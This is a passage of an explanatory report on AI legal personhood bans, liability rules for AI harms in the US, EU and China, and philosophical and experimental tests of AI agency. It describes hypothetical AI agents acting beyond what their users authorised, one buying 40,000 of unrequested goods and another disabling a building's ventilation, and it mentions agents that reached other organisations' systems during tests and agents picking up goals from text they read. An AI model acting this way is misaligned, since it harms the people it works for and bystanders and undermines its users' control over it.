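Claggett drew some mockery on late-night television for the marriage ban. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that the ban would keep an AI tool from making medical or financial decisions for a human spouse.

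The bill's definitions of developer and owner overlap. An "owner" is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise exercises authority over a system. A company that builds a chatbot is therefore both its developer, liable for defects, and an owner, who may be responsible for any harm it causes. The property rule is also unclear when one firm builds a trading agent and another runs it, because the bill does not specify which of them gets the profits.

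The bill also defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that no human specifically programmed, but never uses the term. Its drafters evidently noticed that the traceability assumption can fail. They didn't need a rule for that case, because the owner or user is responsible for the harm whether or not anyone intended it. The bill relies instead on the responsible-person assumption and on the tool assumption, which it states almost word for word.

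### Nine states or twelve

Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, counts at least nine states with laws or bills of this kind: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve since 2022, including Wisconsin, where a bill would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared them not to be conscious. The twelve probably also include Pennsylvania, which other writers mention. They do not include Kentucky, whose proposal came two weeks after the count.

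Only four of these states had enacted a law by September 2026. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the bill had not become law, nor had bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. These legislatures normally finish their sessions by early summer, so the bills have probably lapsed and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in 2027. Ohio's legislature can still pass House Bill 469 until its two-year term ends on 31 December.

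The bills also fall into two groups. Those in the first group, from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, copy Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, as the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721* shows. The Washington bill followed a vote in Everett to give a river legal rights, and its sponsor, Hunter Abell, called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Those in the second group, from Ohio, Wisconsin and again Missouri, make claims about what AI systems are like inside.

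### Declaring a status and declaring a fact

When a legislature enacts that no AI system is a person, it makes this true, at least within the state, because legal personhood is a status that law creates and can withhold. Kurki thinks there are limits to what a legislature can make a person, but those limits don't prevent it from excluding things from personhood. The Ohio House cannot, however, make AI systems nonsentient by voting that they are, just as it cannot settle by vote whether lobsters feel pain.

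A defender of the Ohio bill could reply that it declares AI systems nonsentient only "for all purposes under the laws of this state", so the clause governs how courts treat AI systems and makes no claim about their actual nature. Similarly, a court can declare dead a missing man who may still be alive, so that his wife can remarry and his children can inherit. If he returns, the court can usually undo the declaration. The Ohio bill has no equivalent provision for a system that turns out to be sentient.

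Even on this reading, the clause has no obvious purpose. The bill denies personhood separately, and sentience was never the test for it. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that companies have legal personality without being sentient. The clause isn't needed for liability either, since owners can be liable for dog bites even though dogs are sentient.

The clause could matter where the law is concerned with suffering. If a city wanted to forbid cruelty to AI systems, as states already do for animals, Ohio's clause would undermine the ordinance by denying that those systems can suffer. It might also keep expert evidence about a system's inner states out of court. If a company advertised its companion chatbot as conscious, the clause could make that claim false under state law. This might be the most useful of the three effects, but the sponsors could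 achieve it more directly by regulating the advertisements.

The clause does not settle whether an AI system is an agent in the philosophical sense. Scott suggested that the bill should deny "consciousness" instead of sentience, because animals are sentient but nobody considers them rational decision-makers. He seems concerned with decision-making, which neither word quite captures, since a system could have goals, form plans and carry them out without feeling anything.

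None of the four enacted laws contains a claim about minds. Tennessee came closest, with its definition of "life", and the Senate removed it.

### The sponsors' reasons

Claggett's main reason is accountability. He wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gives the same reason in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, arguing that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto it. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) reports that the concern in Kentucky is criminals who use AI.

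This is a reasonable aim, but so far the danger is mostly hypothetical. No American court has recognised an AI system as a person, so a company's software is not a separate party that could bear liability. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that personhood for programs would cause serious problems for liability but is not the most pressing issue. Personhood bans leave open whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which he would rather have states settle because the liability rules for the two differ greatly.

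Several sponsors also have religious reasons. Claggett appeals to *imago Dei*, the doctrine that only human beings bear God's image, and concludes that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". Mark Pody, who sponsored Tennessee's bill in the Senate, wanted to separate man-made systems from "God-created life", according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Thomsen (2023), a policy analyst for a Christian-conservative group, argued in *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361* that the rights in North Dakota's constitution belong to "a living biological person". The doctrine supports giving human beings a special status more clearly than it supports a prediction about machines, because most people who hold it think that animals feel pain even though animals do not bear God's image either.

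Child safety is the weakest reason for declaring that AI is not a person. The Tennessee sponsors pointed to teenagers who killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots. Those deaths are a strong argument for regulating chatbots, but defining a chatbot as a non-person doesn't make it less dangerous to a lonely teenager. Another Tennessee law, in force since July 2026, addresses the problem more directly by forbidding companies to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

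### Defenders and critics

In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, an essay for The Epoch Times, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) argue that philosophy, law and common sense all require the distinction these states are making between AI and persons. Drawing on Aristotle, they write in their closing passage, which ZeroHedge (2026) reprinted, that AI can help people pursue a good life but cannot deliberate about what such a life requires, and that the law should protect all persons and only persons.

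As an account of who is a person in law, this argument would wrongly exclude newborn babies, who can't deliberate about the good life, and limited companies, which can do so only through the people who run them. It works better as a reason to reserve certain decisions for humans. Many people would not want an AI system to sit on a jury, even if they were happy to let it own a bank account.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) published a more cautious defence, *The Rights Monster*, in November. They argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. Because they do not dismiss artificial consciousness altogether, their argument supports withholding personhood from today's systems much more than it supports a statute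 that declares every future system nonsentient.

The critics mostly agree that present systems should not be legal persons. AI Frontiers objects that the laws rule out options that might later be useful, such as letting an AI own property so that it has a reason to obey the law. It favors narrower bans, for example on AI systems voting or marrying. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws provides for scientific review or contains a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. It proposes that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should force legislators to reconsider the question.

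The essay goes too far when it claims that these laws close the question "permanently", since Idaho could repeal its statute next year by an ordinary majority. But repeal needs somebody to campaign for it, and an AI system has no vote and few supporters in the Idaho legislature. The bans also stop judges from deciding the question case by case, which is how American law usually adapts to new things. This does little harm at present when a law only denies a status nobody is seeking. The objection is stronger against the nonsentience clauses, because a mistake there could lead people to ignore real suffering, and the clauses have so little benefit.

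### A company with a human name on the paperwork

Suppose a retired teacher in Boise is the only owner and manager of a small company that sells garden tools online. Every morning an AI agent sends her proposals on prices, suppliers and staff, and she approves them. After a few months she gives the agent her passwords and stops reading the proposals.

Idaho's law does not affect this arrangement. The agent doesn't need legal personhood because it acts through the company, which is already a person and whose status the statute expressly protects. Utah's law has the same gap. The definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee could keep the agent from being the company's manager if a statute required the manager to be a "person", but here the teacher holds that post. Tennessee's sponsors gave AI chief executives as one reason for their bill, but at most it can deny a machine the title. AI Frontiers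 notes that the exclusion laws do not address whether non-persons can run corporations.

Ohio's bill goes further by forbidding an AI system to "serve as" a manager or in a similar role, which a court could apply to an agent that does the job without the title. However, the only stated consequence is that a purported appointment is void, and nobody has appointed the agent to anything. The property clause provides that an AI system is not a legal entity capable of controlling an account, but it does not forbid the teacher to share her password.

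The provision most likely to affect her requires owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect people's welfare or property. Neglecting this duty may count as negligence. That gives her a reason to start reading the list again, though a court would normally get involved only after somebody was harmed. Even then, an injured customer's claim would be mainly against the company, which might own little more than garden tools. An ordinary company can already be the shield that the sponsors fear, as in the example of the delivery robot in Ghent. The bill would let a claimant pursue the people behind an AI company if they had deliberately underfunded it, but the teacher may never have thought about the company's funding.

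To stop the agent from running the company, a law would have to regulate who makes the company's decisions, whatever the agent's legal status. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations include control by natural persons. Enforcing such a rule would require distinguishing a manager who follows good advice from one who only signs off on the agent's decisions, and the company's records could look the same in both cases.

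## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm

If the garden-tool company in Boise injured a customer, she would have to sue the company or its owner, because the AI agent that runs the business can't be a defendant. She would also need a legal ground for making one of them pay. Fault liability makes people pay for harm they cause on purpose or through carelessness. Strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful, for example because they sold a defective product or kept a dangerous animal. Vicarious liability makes them pay for someone else's wrong, as an employer does when an employee carelessly injures a customer.

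When the law treats an AI system as a tool, fault liability falls on whoever handled the tool carelessly, such as a developer who skipped a test or a user who ignored a warning. Product liability, the form of strict liability that matters most for AI, falls on whoever made or sold the tool if it was defective. Vicarious liability, such as a builder's liability for his apprentice's wrongdoing, does not apply because it requires a second person who did wrong, and a tool is not a person.

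This can leave a victim worse off. If a human courier had carelessly ridden into the cyclist in Ghent, his employer would have owed her the €200,000, however well it had trained him. A robot can't be careless in the legal sense, so under fault liability she has to show that the company itself was careless, and it wasn't. A company could therefore reduce what it owes by replacing couriers with robots that are just as dangerous. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have suggested holding AI programs to objective standards of behaviour and making the people who use them responsible for the result. That would let the cyclist claim from the company without making the robot a legal person.

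Treating AI as a tool also removes a defense. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee caused by showing that the employee was acting outside the scope of the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, asks whether owners of "rogue" AI will try the same argument. The argument should fail while the law treats AI as a tool, because a tool doesn't have a job whose scope it could exceed.

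### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), replaces 1985 rules written with physical goods in mind. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied fault liability to a chatbot partly because Chinese rules classify generative AI as a service. An EU provider could not escape strict liability by calling its AI system a service, because the directive covers software supplied as a service.

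The directive does not define AI and does not need to, because it treats software as a product. A minimax chess program is therefore a product under the directive, even though the European Commission excludes it from the AI Act.

EU directives take effect through national laws, and this one applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). In August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law. Twelve more countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the older national law or claim compensation from the state for its delay. Judges must interpret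 the older law in line with the directive as far as they can.

#### Defects that a product learns

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" is still liable when that behaviour hurts someone.

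This would help the cyclist in Ghent. Since the robot learned its shortcut on the streets, its maker could normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. But that defence is not available for defects in software the maker still controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. The €200,000 would be recoverable because the directive covers all material losses resulting from an injury.

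The rule does not depend on the traceability assumption. Nobody told the robot to save time by cutting across the cycle lane, and the cyclist doesn't have to show that anybody did. She still has to show that the robot was defective, and a single accident may not prove that. If the robots had far fewer accidents than human couriers, the maker could argue that the public was not entitled to expect them to be safer.

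The manufacturer's other argument would be the development-risk defence, which applies if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect at any time while the product was under its control. Whether this works depends on how broadly a court describes the defect. Robotics engineers know that a learning robot may pick up unsafe routes, but nobody could have known that this robot would cross this lane. Accepting the narrower description would excuse manufacturers in the very cases the preamble is meant to address, which is a good reason to reject it. Countries may also remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for nearly all products but not for genetically engineered ones.

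Continuous learning can also restart the period for bringing a claim, which normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market. If the learning substantially modifies an AI system, then under the preamble the system counts as newly marketed at that moment. A robot sold in November 2026 under the old rules might therefore come under the new ones if learning substantially modified it in 2027, even if no one resold it.

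#### Proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hopeless for most people suing over a neural network, so the directive tells judges when to presume part of the case:

- A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
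- It presumes the link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof would be excessively difficult, usually because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is at least likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove.

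The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act. If the Act requires a system to keep logs and it keeps none, a court may presume that the system was defective. But the Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so for the directive's first year courts will have to base this presumption mostly on breaches of other safety laws.

#### What the directive leaves out

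Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, property used only for work, and data used for work. It also excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss (financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data). A manufacturer can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to the victim.

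Information is not a product either. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice in a column did not make a newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider would argue that the answer was information, and the reader would argue that the software had malfunctioned. The directive does not settle the point, but the reader has the better argument, because the software generates the answer, whereas a newspaper only carries what somebody wrote.

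### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion directive for claims that depend on fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have required courts to presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. Suppose a translator loses a contract because an AI system wrongly marks her as a fraudster, and she can prove the company neglected to check the system's data. She would normally also have to prove that this neglect caused the false mark. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed that it did if the link was reasonably likely.

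The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had taken a similar view of autonomous AI agents at a summit in Dublin the week before, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

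EU law has no common rule for harm unlike the kind an exploding product causes, such as the translator's lost contract. Neither side's argument quite describes this gap. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives an injured person no right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive covers the phone charger and treats AI software the same way.

The withdrawn directive would have filled only part of that gap. It would have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have made anyone liable without fault, and it would have left national law to decide which losses count. French law quite generally compensates financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly does not. Van Sparrentak wants to go further, with a law that also covers testing and development. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached other organisations' systems during tests. Even if the Product Liability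 Directive applied to a system still in testing, an organisation could not claim under it.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California took a narrower approach in Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys it.

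The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the Air Canada case as an attempt at the argument the bill prohibits, but the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The Assembly committee's analysis justifies the prohibition with the tool assumption: AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". The Assembly committee also expected the traceability assumption to fail sometimes, because some AI actions would not be traceable to any human design choice, but it wanted humans to remain liable anyway.

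The version before the Senate committee in June 2025 still contained only the bar. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The enacted section adds a subsection that preserves evidence on those three subjects. The Assembly committee had quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. The final text allows that argument, which undoes part of the bill's purpose.

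#### Whether autonomy returns through foreseeability

Suppose a landlord in Fresno uses an AI agent to reduce the heating costs of an apartment block. The agent switches off the ventilation at night to save money, and a tenant falls ill from carbon monoxide. The agent's developer is not allowed to tell the jury that the agent did this by itself, but it can argue that months of testing gave no sign that the agent would interfere with the ventilation, and that no careful developer would have expected it to.

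The jury hears almost the same story in both versions, but the first would be a complete defense whatever the developer had done. In the second, the developer's own conduct is the issue, and the developer may have to explain why a program for reducing bills could switch off the ventilation at all. Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight because these are now their best evidence.

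The strength of the second argument depends on how specifically the developer had to foresee the harm. California courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In 1974 a drunk driver's car left the road near Los Angeles and hit a telephone booth while a man inside struggled to open its jammed door. The phone company argued that nobody could have foreseen this. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 1983 and let a jury decide, because the precise way an accident happens need not be predictable. By the same reasoning, the developer in Fresno only had to foresee that an agent controlling a building's air might make the air unsafe.

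A company that advertises its agent's ability to find its own solutions will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a harmful one. That argument is stronger if nobody in the industry had seen that kind of harm before.

A defendant can also argue that someone else was at fault. The developer can blame the landlord for ignoring an alarm, the landlord can blame the developer for poor instructions, and both can blame the company that trained the underlying model. The section allows this because it preserves evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". Reading "entity" to include the AI itself, as a lawyer might suggest, would cancel the bar. If all of these parties were careful, the tenant can't recover for negligence. The Assembly committee and Baker Botts both point out that the bill did not create strict liability, as TechNet had warned it would. To recover under strict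 liability, the tenant would need a product liability claim.

### Whether AI is a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and much of it developed around physical goods. American courts have not agreed on whether to treat AI applications as products. The Assembly committee notes that if courts treated some of them as products, an injured person could recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible for the defect.

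In 2020 a federal appeals court considered a program that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A New Jersey court had released a man, allegedly in reliance on the program, and he was accused of a murder three days later. The victim's mother sued the program's makers. The appeals court held that the program was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially, and because information and recommendations are not products.

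In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida reached a different result in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The judge let the product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in it. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties later agreed to settle.

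The distinction between an app and its ideas resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. It works well for age checks but is harder to apply to a language model's output, because the model's design consists largely of its tendency to produce some outputs rather than others. If a chatbot often encourages users' despair, one could call that either an idea in its output or a fault in its training.

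The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the main question. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of an AI system covers objectives defined by humans or machines, which corrects the federal definition in section 9401(3), where only human-defined objectives are mentioned. Congress could evidently drop the traceability assumption while keeping the tool assumption.

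Other states have legislated piecemeal. Since 2024, Utah, which also denies AI legal personhood, has barred companies accused of breaking its consumer protection laws from arguing in their defense that generative AI made the statement or did the act. Texas's AI law, which took effect on the same day as California's section, focuses on intentional misconduct, as Baker Botts notes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so the tenant in Fresno could not sue under it even if someone had meant to harm her.

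### An agent that spends 40,000

A longer example shows how these rules work together. A man asks a purchasing agent to restock his kitchen cupboards and leaves for a ten-day holiday. The agent orders the supplies, then spends 40,000 in local currency on camping equipment he never asked for. One item is a portable power station with a faulty battery. A courier leaves it by the fence, where it overheats and sets fire to a neighbour's garage. The garage costs 30,000 to rebuild, and the fire also destroys 8,000 worth of tools that the neighbour, an electrician, uses only for work. The seller and the battery's maker are solvent companies in the same place as the two neighbours.

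#### The money

The man is probably bound by the purchases in California, the EU and China, because the law treats the agent's orders as his. His best remedy may be to return the goods under rules that have nothing to do with AI. EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Chinese consumers generally have seven days. Californians have no such general right and depend on the shop's policy. If the parcels arrived the day after he left, he would be home in time to return them in the EU but not in China.

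His bank is unlikely to help. US federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, meaning transfers started without actual authority by a *person* other than the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, no other person started the transfer. He would normally be unprotected even if he had given his card to a human assistant, because the law excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave access. Banks are also writing customers' liability for agents' transactions into their terms. Since 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo has treated an AI agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from those three banks. Such terms can't take away protection that the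 federal statute gives, so the statute would prevail if a court decided that a transfer by an agent was unauthorised. Lawyers expect litigation over this, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

JPMorgan goes further and blocks outside agents from customers' accounts, according to *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026). That would not necessarily have prevented the purchases, because an agent can pay with a card that the shop already has on file, as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

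That leaves the company that provides the agent. In California, section 1714.46 would bar it from arguing that the agent made the purchase autonomously. But the company doesn't need that argument, because American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, generally does not compensate a customer for a purely financial loss governed by his contract with the company, and the contract probably limits what the company owes. The man would have a stronger case if the company had promised that the agent would ask before buying anything, because he could then claim that it broke its promise or misled him.

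In the EU, the Product Liability Directive does not cover his loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), whoever sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries and lost data, but not for lost money. He can still argue that the agent did not work as the contract required. EU consumer law may invalidate unfair limits on the company's liability, but whether he gets damages depends on national law. A claim outside the contract is more likely to succeed in France than in Germany.

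In China, a user harmed by an AI agent would have to show that the provider was at fault, unless he relied on his contract. The agent's autonomy would help him show fault, because the provider's duty of care increases with autonomy under the Supreme People's Court's commentary. The official Opinions on AI agents would also help, because they prohibit an agent from exceeding what its user has authorised. It is less certain that a Chinese court would compensate him for a purely financial loss outside a contract.

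#### The fire

The neighbour's claim is much easier. In all three places she can sue the maker of the power station without proving fault, and it doesn't matter that an AI agent ordered it. In California she can also sue the shop, and perhaps the online marketplace. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer, even though another company had sold it through the site. In China she can sue either the maker or the seller.

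The EU directive covers the garage but not her tools, because she used them only for work. She has to claim those 8,000 euros under national law, which usually means proving that the maker was careless.

She might also consider suing the agent's provider, since the battery would not have been by the fence without the agent. This claim would probably fail in every jurisdiction. Courts normally limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Letting an agent buy things without asking is careless because it may waste the user's money, but it does not make batteries more likely to catch fire. The result would be different if the agent had ignored a recall notice or chosen an uncertified battery to save money.

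| Loss | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 for the goods, if he can't return them | The user, unless the provider broke a promise or misled him | The user, unless he has a claim under the contract or national fault law | The user, unless the provider was at fault or broke the contract |
| 30,000 for the garage | The battery's maker or the shop, without fault | The battery's maker, without fault | The battery's maker or the shop, without fault |
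| 8,000 for the work tools | The same as for the garage | Outside the directive; usually the maker, if it was careless | The same as for the garage |

The neighbour in the EU is in a weaker position if the agent ordered from outside the EU. The directive then lets her sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue a company that handled at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch. A distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, is liable if it can't name a responsible company within a month. The directive lists so many parties to try to make the responsible-person assumption true. The assumption can still fail if a foreign shop packed the parcel itself and sent it by ordinary post, because the directive excludes postal services. The neighbour would then have to pursue the maker abroad or hope that her country has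 a compensation fund.

### How far the definition of AI decides liability

The definition of AI has almost no effect on who pays in this example. The directive doesn't define AI. California's section does, but it only bars an argument the provider would not have needed. The battery's maker pays for the garage because a battery is a product, and the man bears the 40,000 loss because it is purely financial and falls under a contract.

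A definition matters more when a safety duty depends on it. Suppose a hospital program that works like the minimax chess program sends a patient home by mistake. If the Commission is right that such programs are not AI systems, the AI Act imposes no duties on the program's provider, and the patient can't use a breach of the Act to have a court presume a defect. She can still sue, because the program is software. The definition would matter most under the AI LEAD Act, where a system that didn't meet it would give rise to no federal claim.

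The example of the 40,000 also shows that it is not enough to know who is responsible for a system. The man knows who provided the agent, who sold the goods and which bank made the payments, but he may still have to bear the whole loss. A legislature could change this by requiring providers to refund purchases that nobody requested, much as banks already refund many fraudulent payments. It could do so without deciding whether the agent acts in its own right, but it would have to decide what counts as a request, which is difficult if the user has told his agent to buy "whatever we need".

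## Hard cases: systems that act on goals of their own

The agent that spent 40,000 on camping equipment may have misread its instructions, or it may have been pursuing a goal nobody had given it. Nobody had to find out which, because the answer would not have changed who paid. This makes the case easier for judges, but it leaves the traceability assumption untested. Testing it would require a system with goals that no person gave it, and finding one would first require recognising a genuine agent, which philosophers define as something that acts for its own reasons.

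### How to recognise a genuine agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent if an observer can predict its behaviour well and often by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and working out what it would then do. He called this approach the "intentional stance". A chess program passes this test because an opponent who assumes that it is trying to win will anticipate its moves better than one who studies its circuits. A volcano fails because geology predicts its behaviour better than any guess about what it wants.

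An obvious objection is that this makes agency depend on the observer. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List prefers a definition with three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on its picture of the world to get what it wants. The definition does not mention biology, and List thinks that companies and nation states meet it, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what these bodies do without attributing goals to them. A group of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street does not meet it.

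On this view, good predictions are only evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes this comparison and also explains that a goal controls an action when the system would not have acted without the goal, and with the goal would also have acted in similar circumstances.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that an engineer could run. A system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with a 90 percent chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10 percent chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for only 75 percent of the time. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and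 heading left with probability 0.30. The experimenters then swap the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to find out. Whether it switches to heading left shows whether it had been going right because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems that learn by trial and error the same way, because these stop adapting when their training ends.

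This supports something close to the traceability assumption, at least for simple systems, which get their goals from whatever made them. The assumption is harder to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, which can change its plan mid-task because of something it reads. If the museum's inbox agent had read that removing the contact address would double the number of emails, it would presumably have left the address alone, and so passed the test without its makers.

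Regulators may find a scale more useful than a yes-or-no test of agency. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change, and in what surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. The Go program AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, while Waymo's driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2. Autonomy here means operating independently, so the car can score highly without choosing its destination.

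The top level of goal complexity is for systems that can generate their own goals without limit and interpret vague instructions. None of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate reaches it. But these are very different abilities. Any useful assistant has to interpret vague instructions, whereas a system that generated its own goals might falsify the traceability assumption. The scale also measures how complicated a goal is, not where it came from, so it would give a low score to a system with one simple goal of its own, even though that system might be the one to worry about.

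### What experiments in 2026 found

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of an open coding model as it worked through lists of two to four small programming tasks. Attention heads are the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier text, and the team found 122 whose output encodes the next sub-goal, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They could get a correct description of the sub-goal from this output about nine times in ten, three tokens (word fragments) before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied the encoding into a half-written program in another language, the model usually carried out the copied sub-goal. The encoding therefore helps to cause the action, which is roughly what List means by control.

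The model does not seem to hold on to its sub-goal, though. It repeatedly re-reads the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains. When the researchers changed what a larger set of heads could read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 percent of the time. Whether such a model has goals depends partly on the theory. A goal that the model repeatedly looks up does not qualify if an intention has to be a single lasting commitment, but it does if a system only has to represent its goal whenever the goal causes behaviour.

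The traceability assumption held in this experiment because an investigator could trace each goal to a line that a person had put in the prompt. But the text that an AI agent re-reads as it works also comes to include web pages, messages from other agents and its own notes, and the agent might pick up a goal from any of these.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small open model navigate mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the exit in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers also found a rough map of the maze in the model's internal states. Picking up the useless key looks like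 pursuing a goal that nobody set, but a more modest explanation is that the model learned in training that keys are usually worth having.

Several writers think language models only simulate agency. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model's words have only borrowed meaning, that the model doesn't commit itself to them or act on reasons, and that picking words partly at random is not choosing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the models as "high-capacity simulators" without unified beliefs or intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

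Part of this case is that a model is just a machine for calculating probabilities. List replies that a neuroscientist can describe a voter as a set of firing neurons, and the voter still has reasons for her vote. The point about commitment is stronger, because a person who makes a promise can be held to it and can feel bound by it, and nothing in either experiment resembles that. But commitment concerns moral responsibility, and a system can have goals that cause its actions without being able to commit itself to anything.

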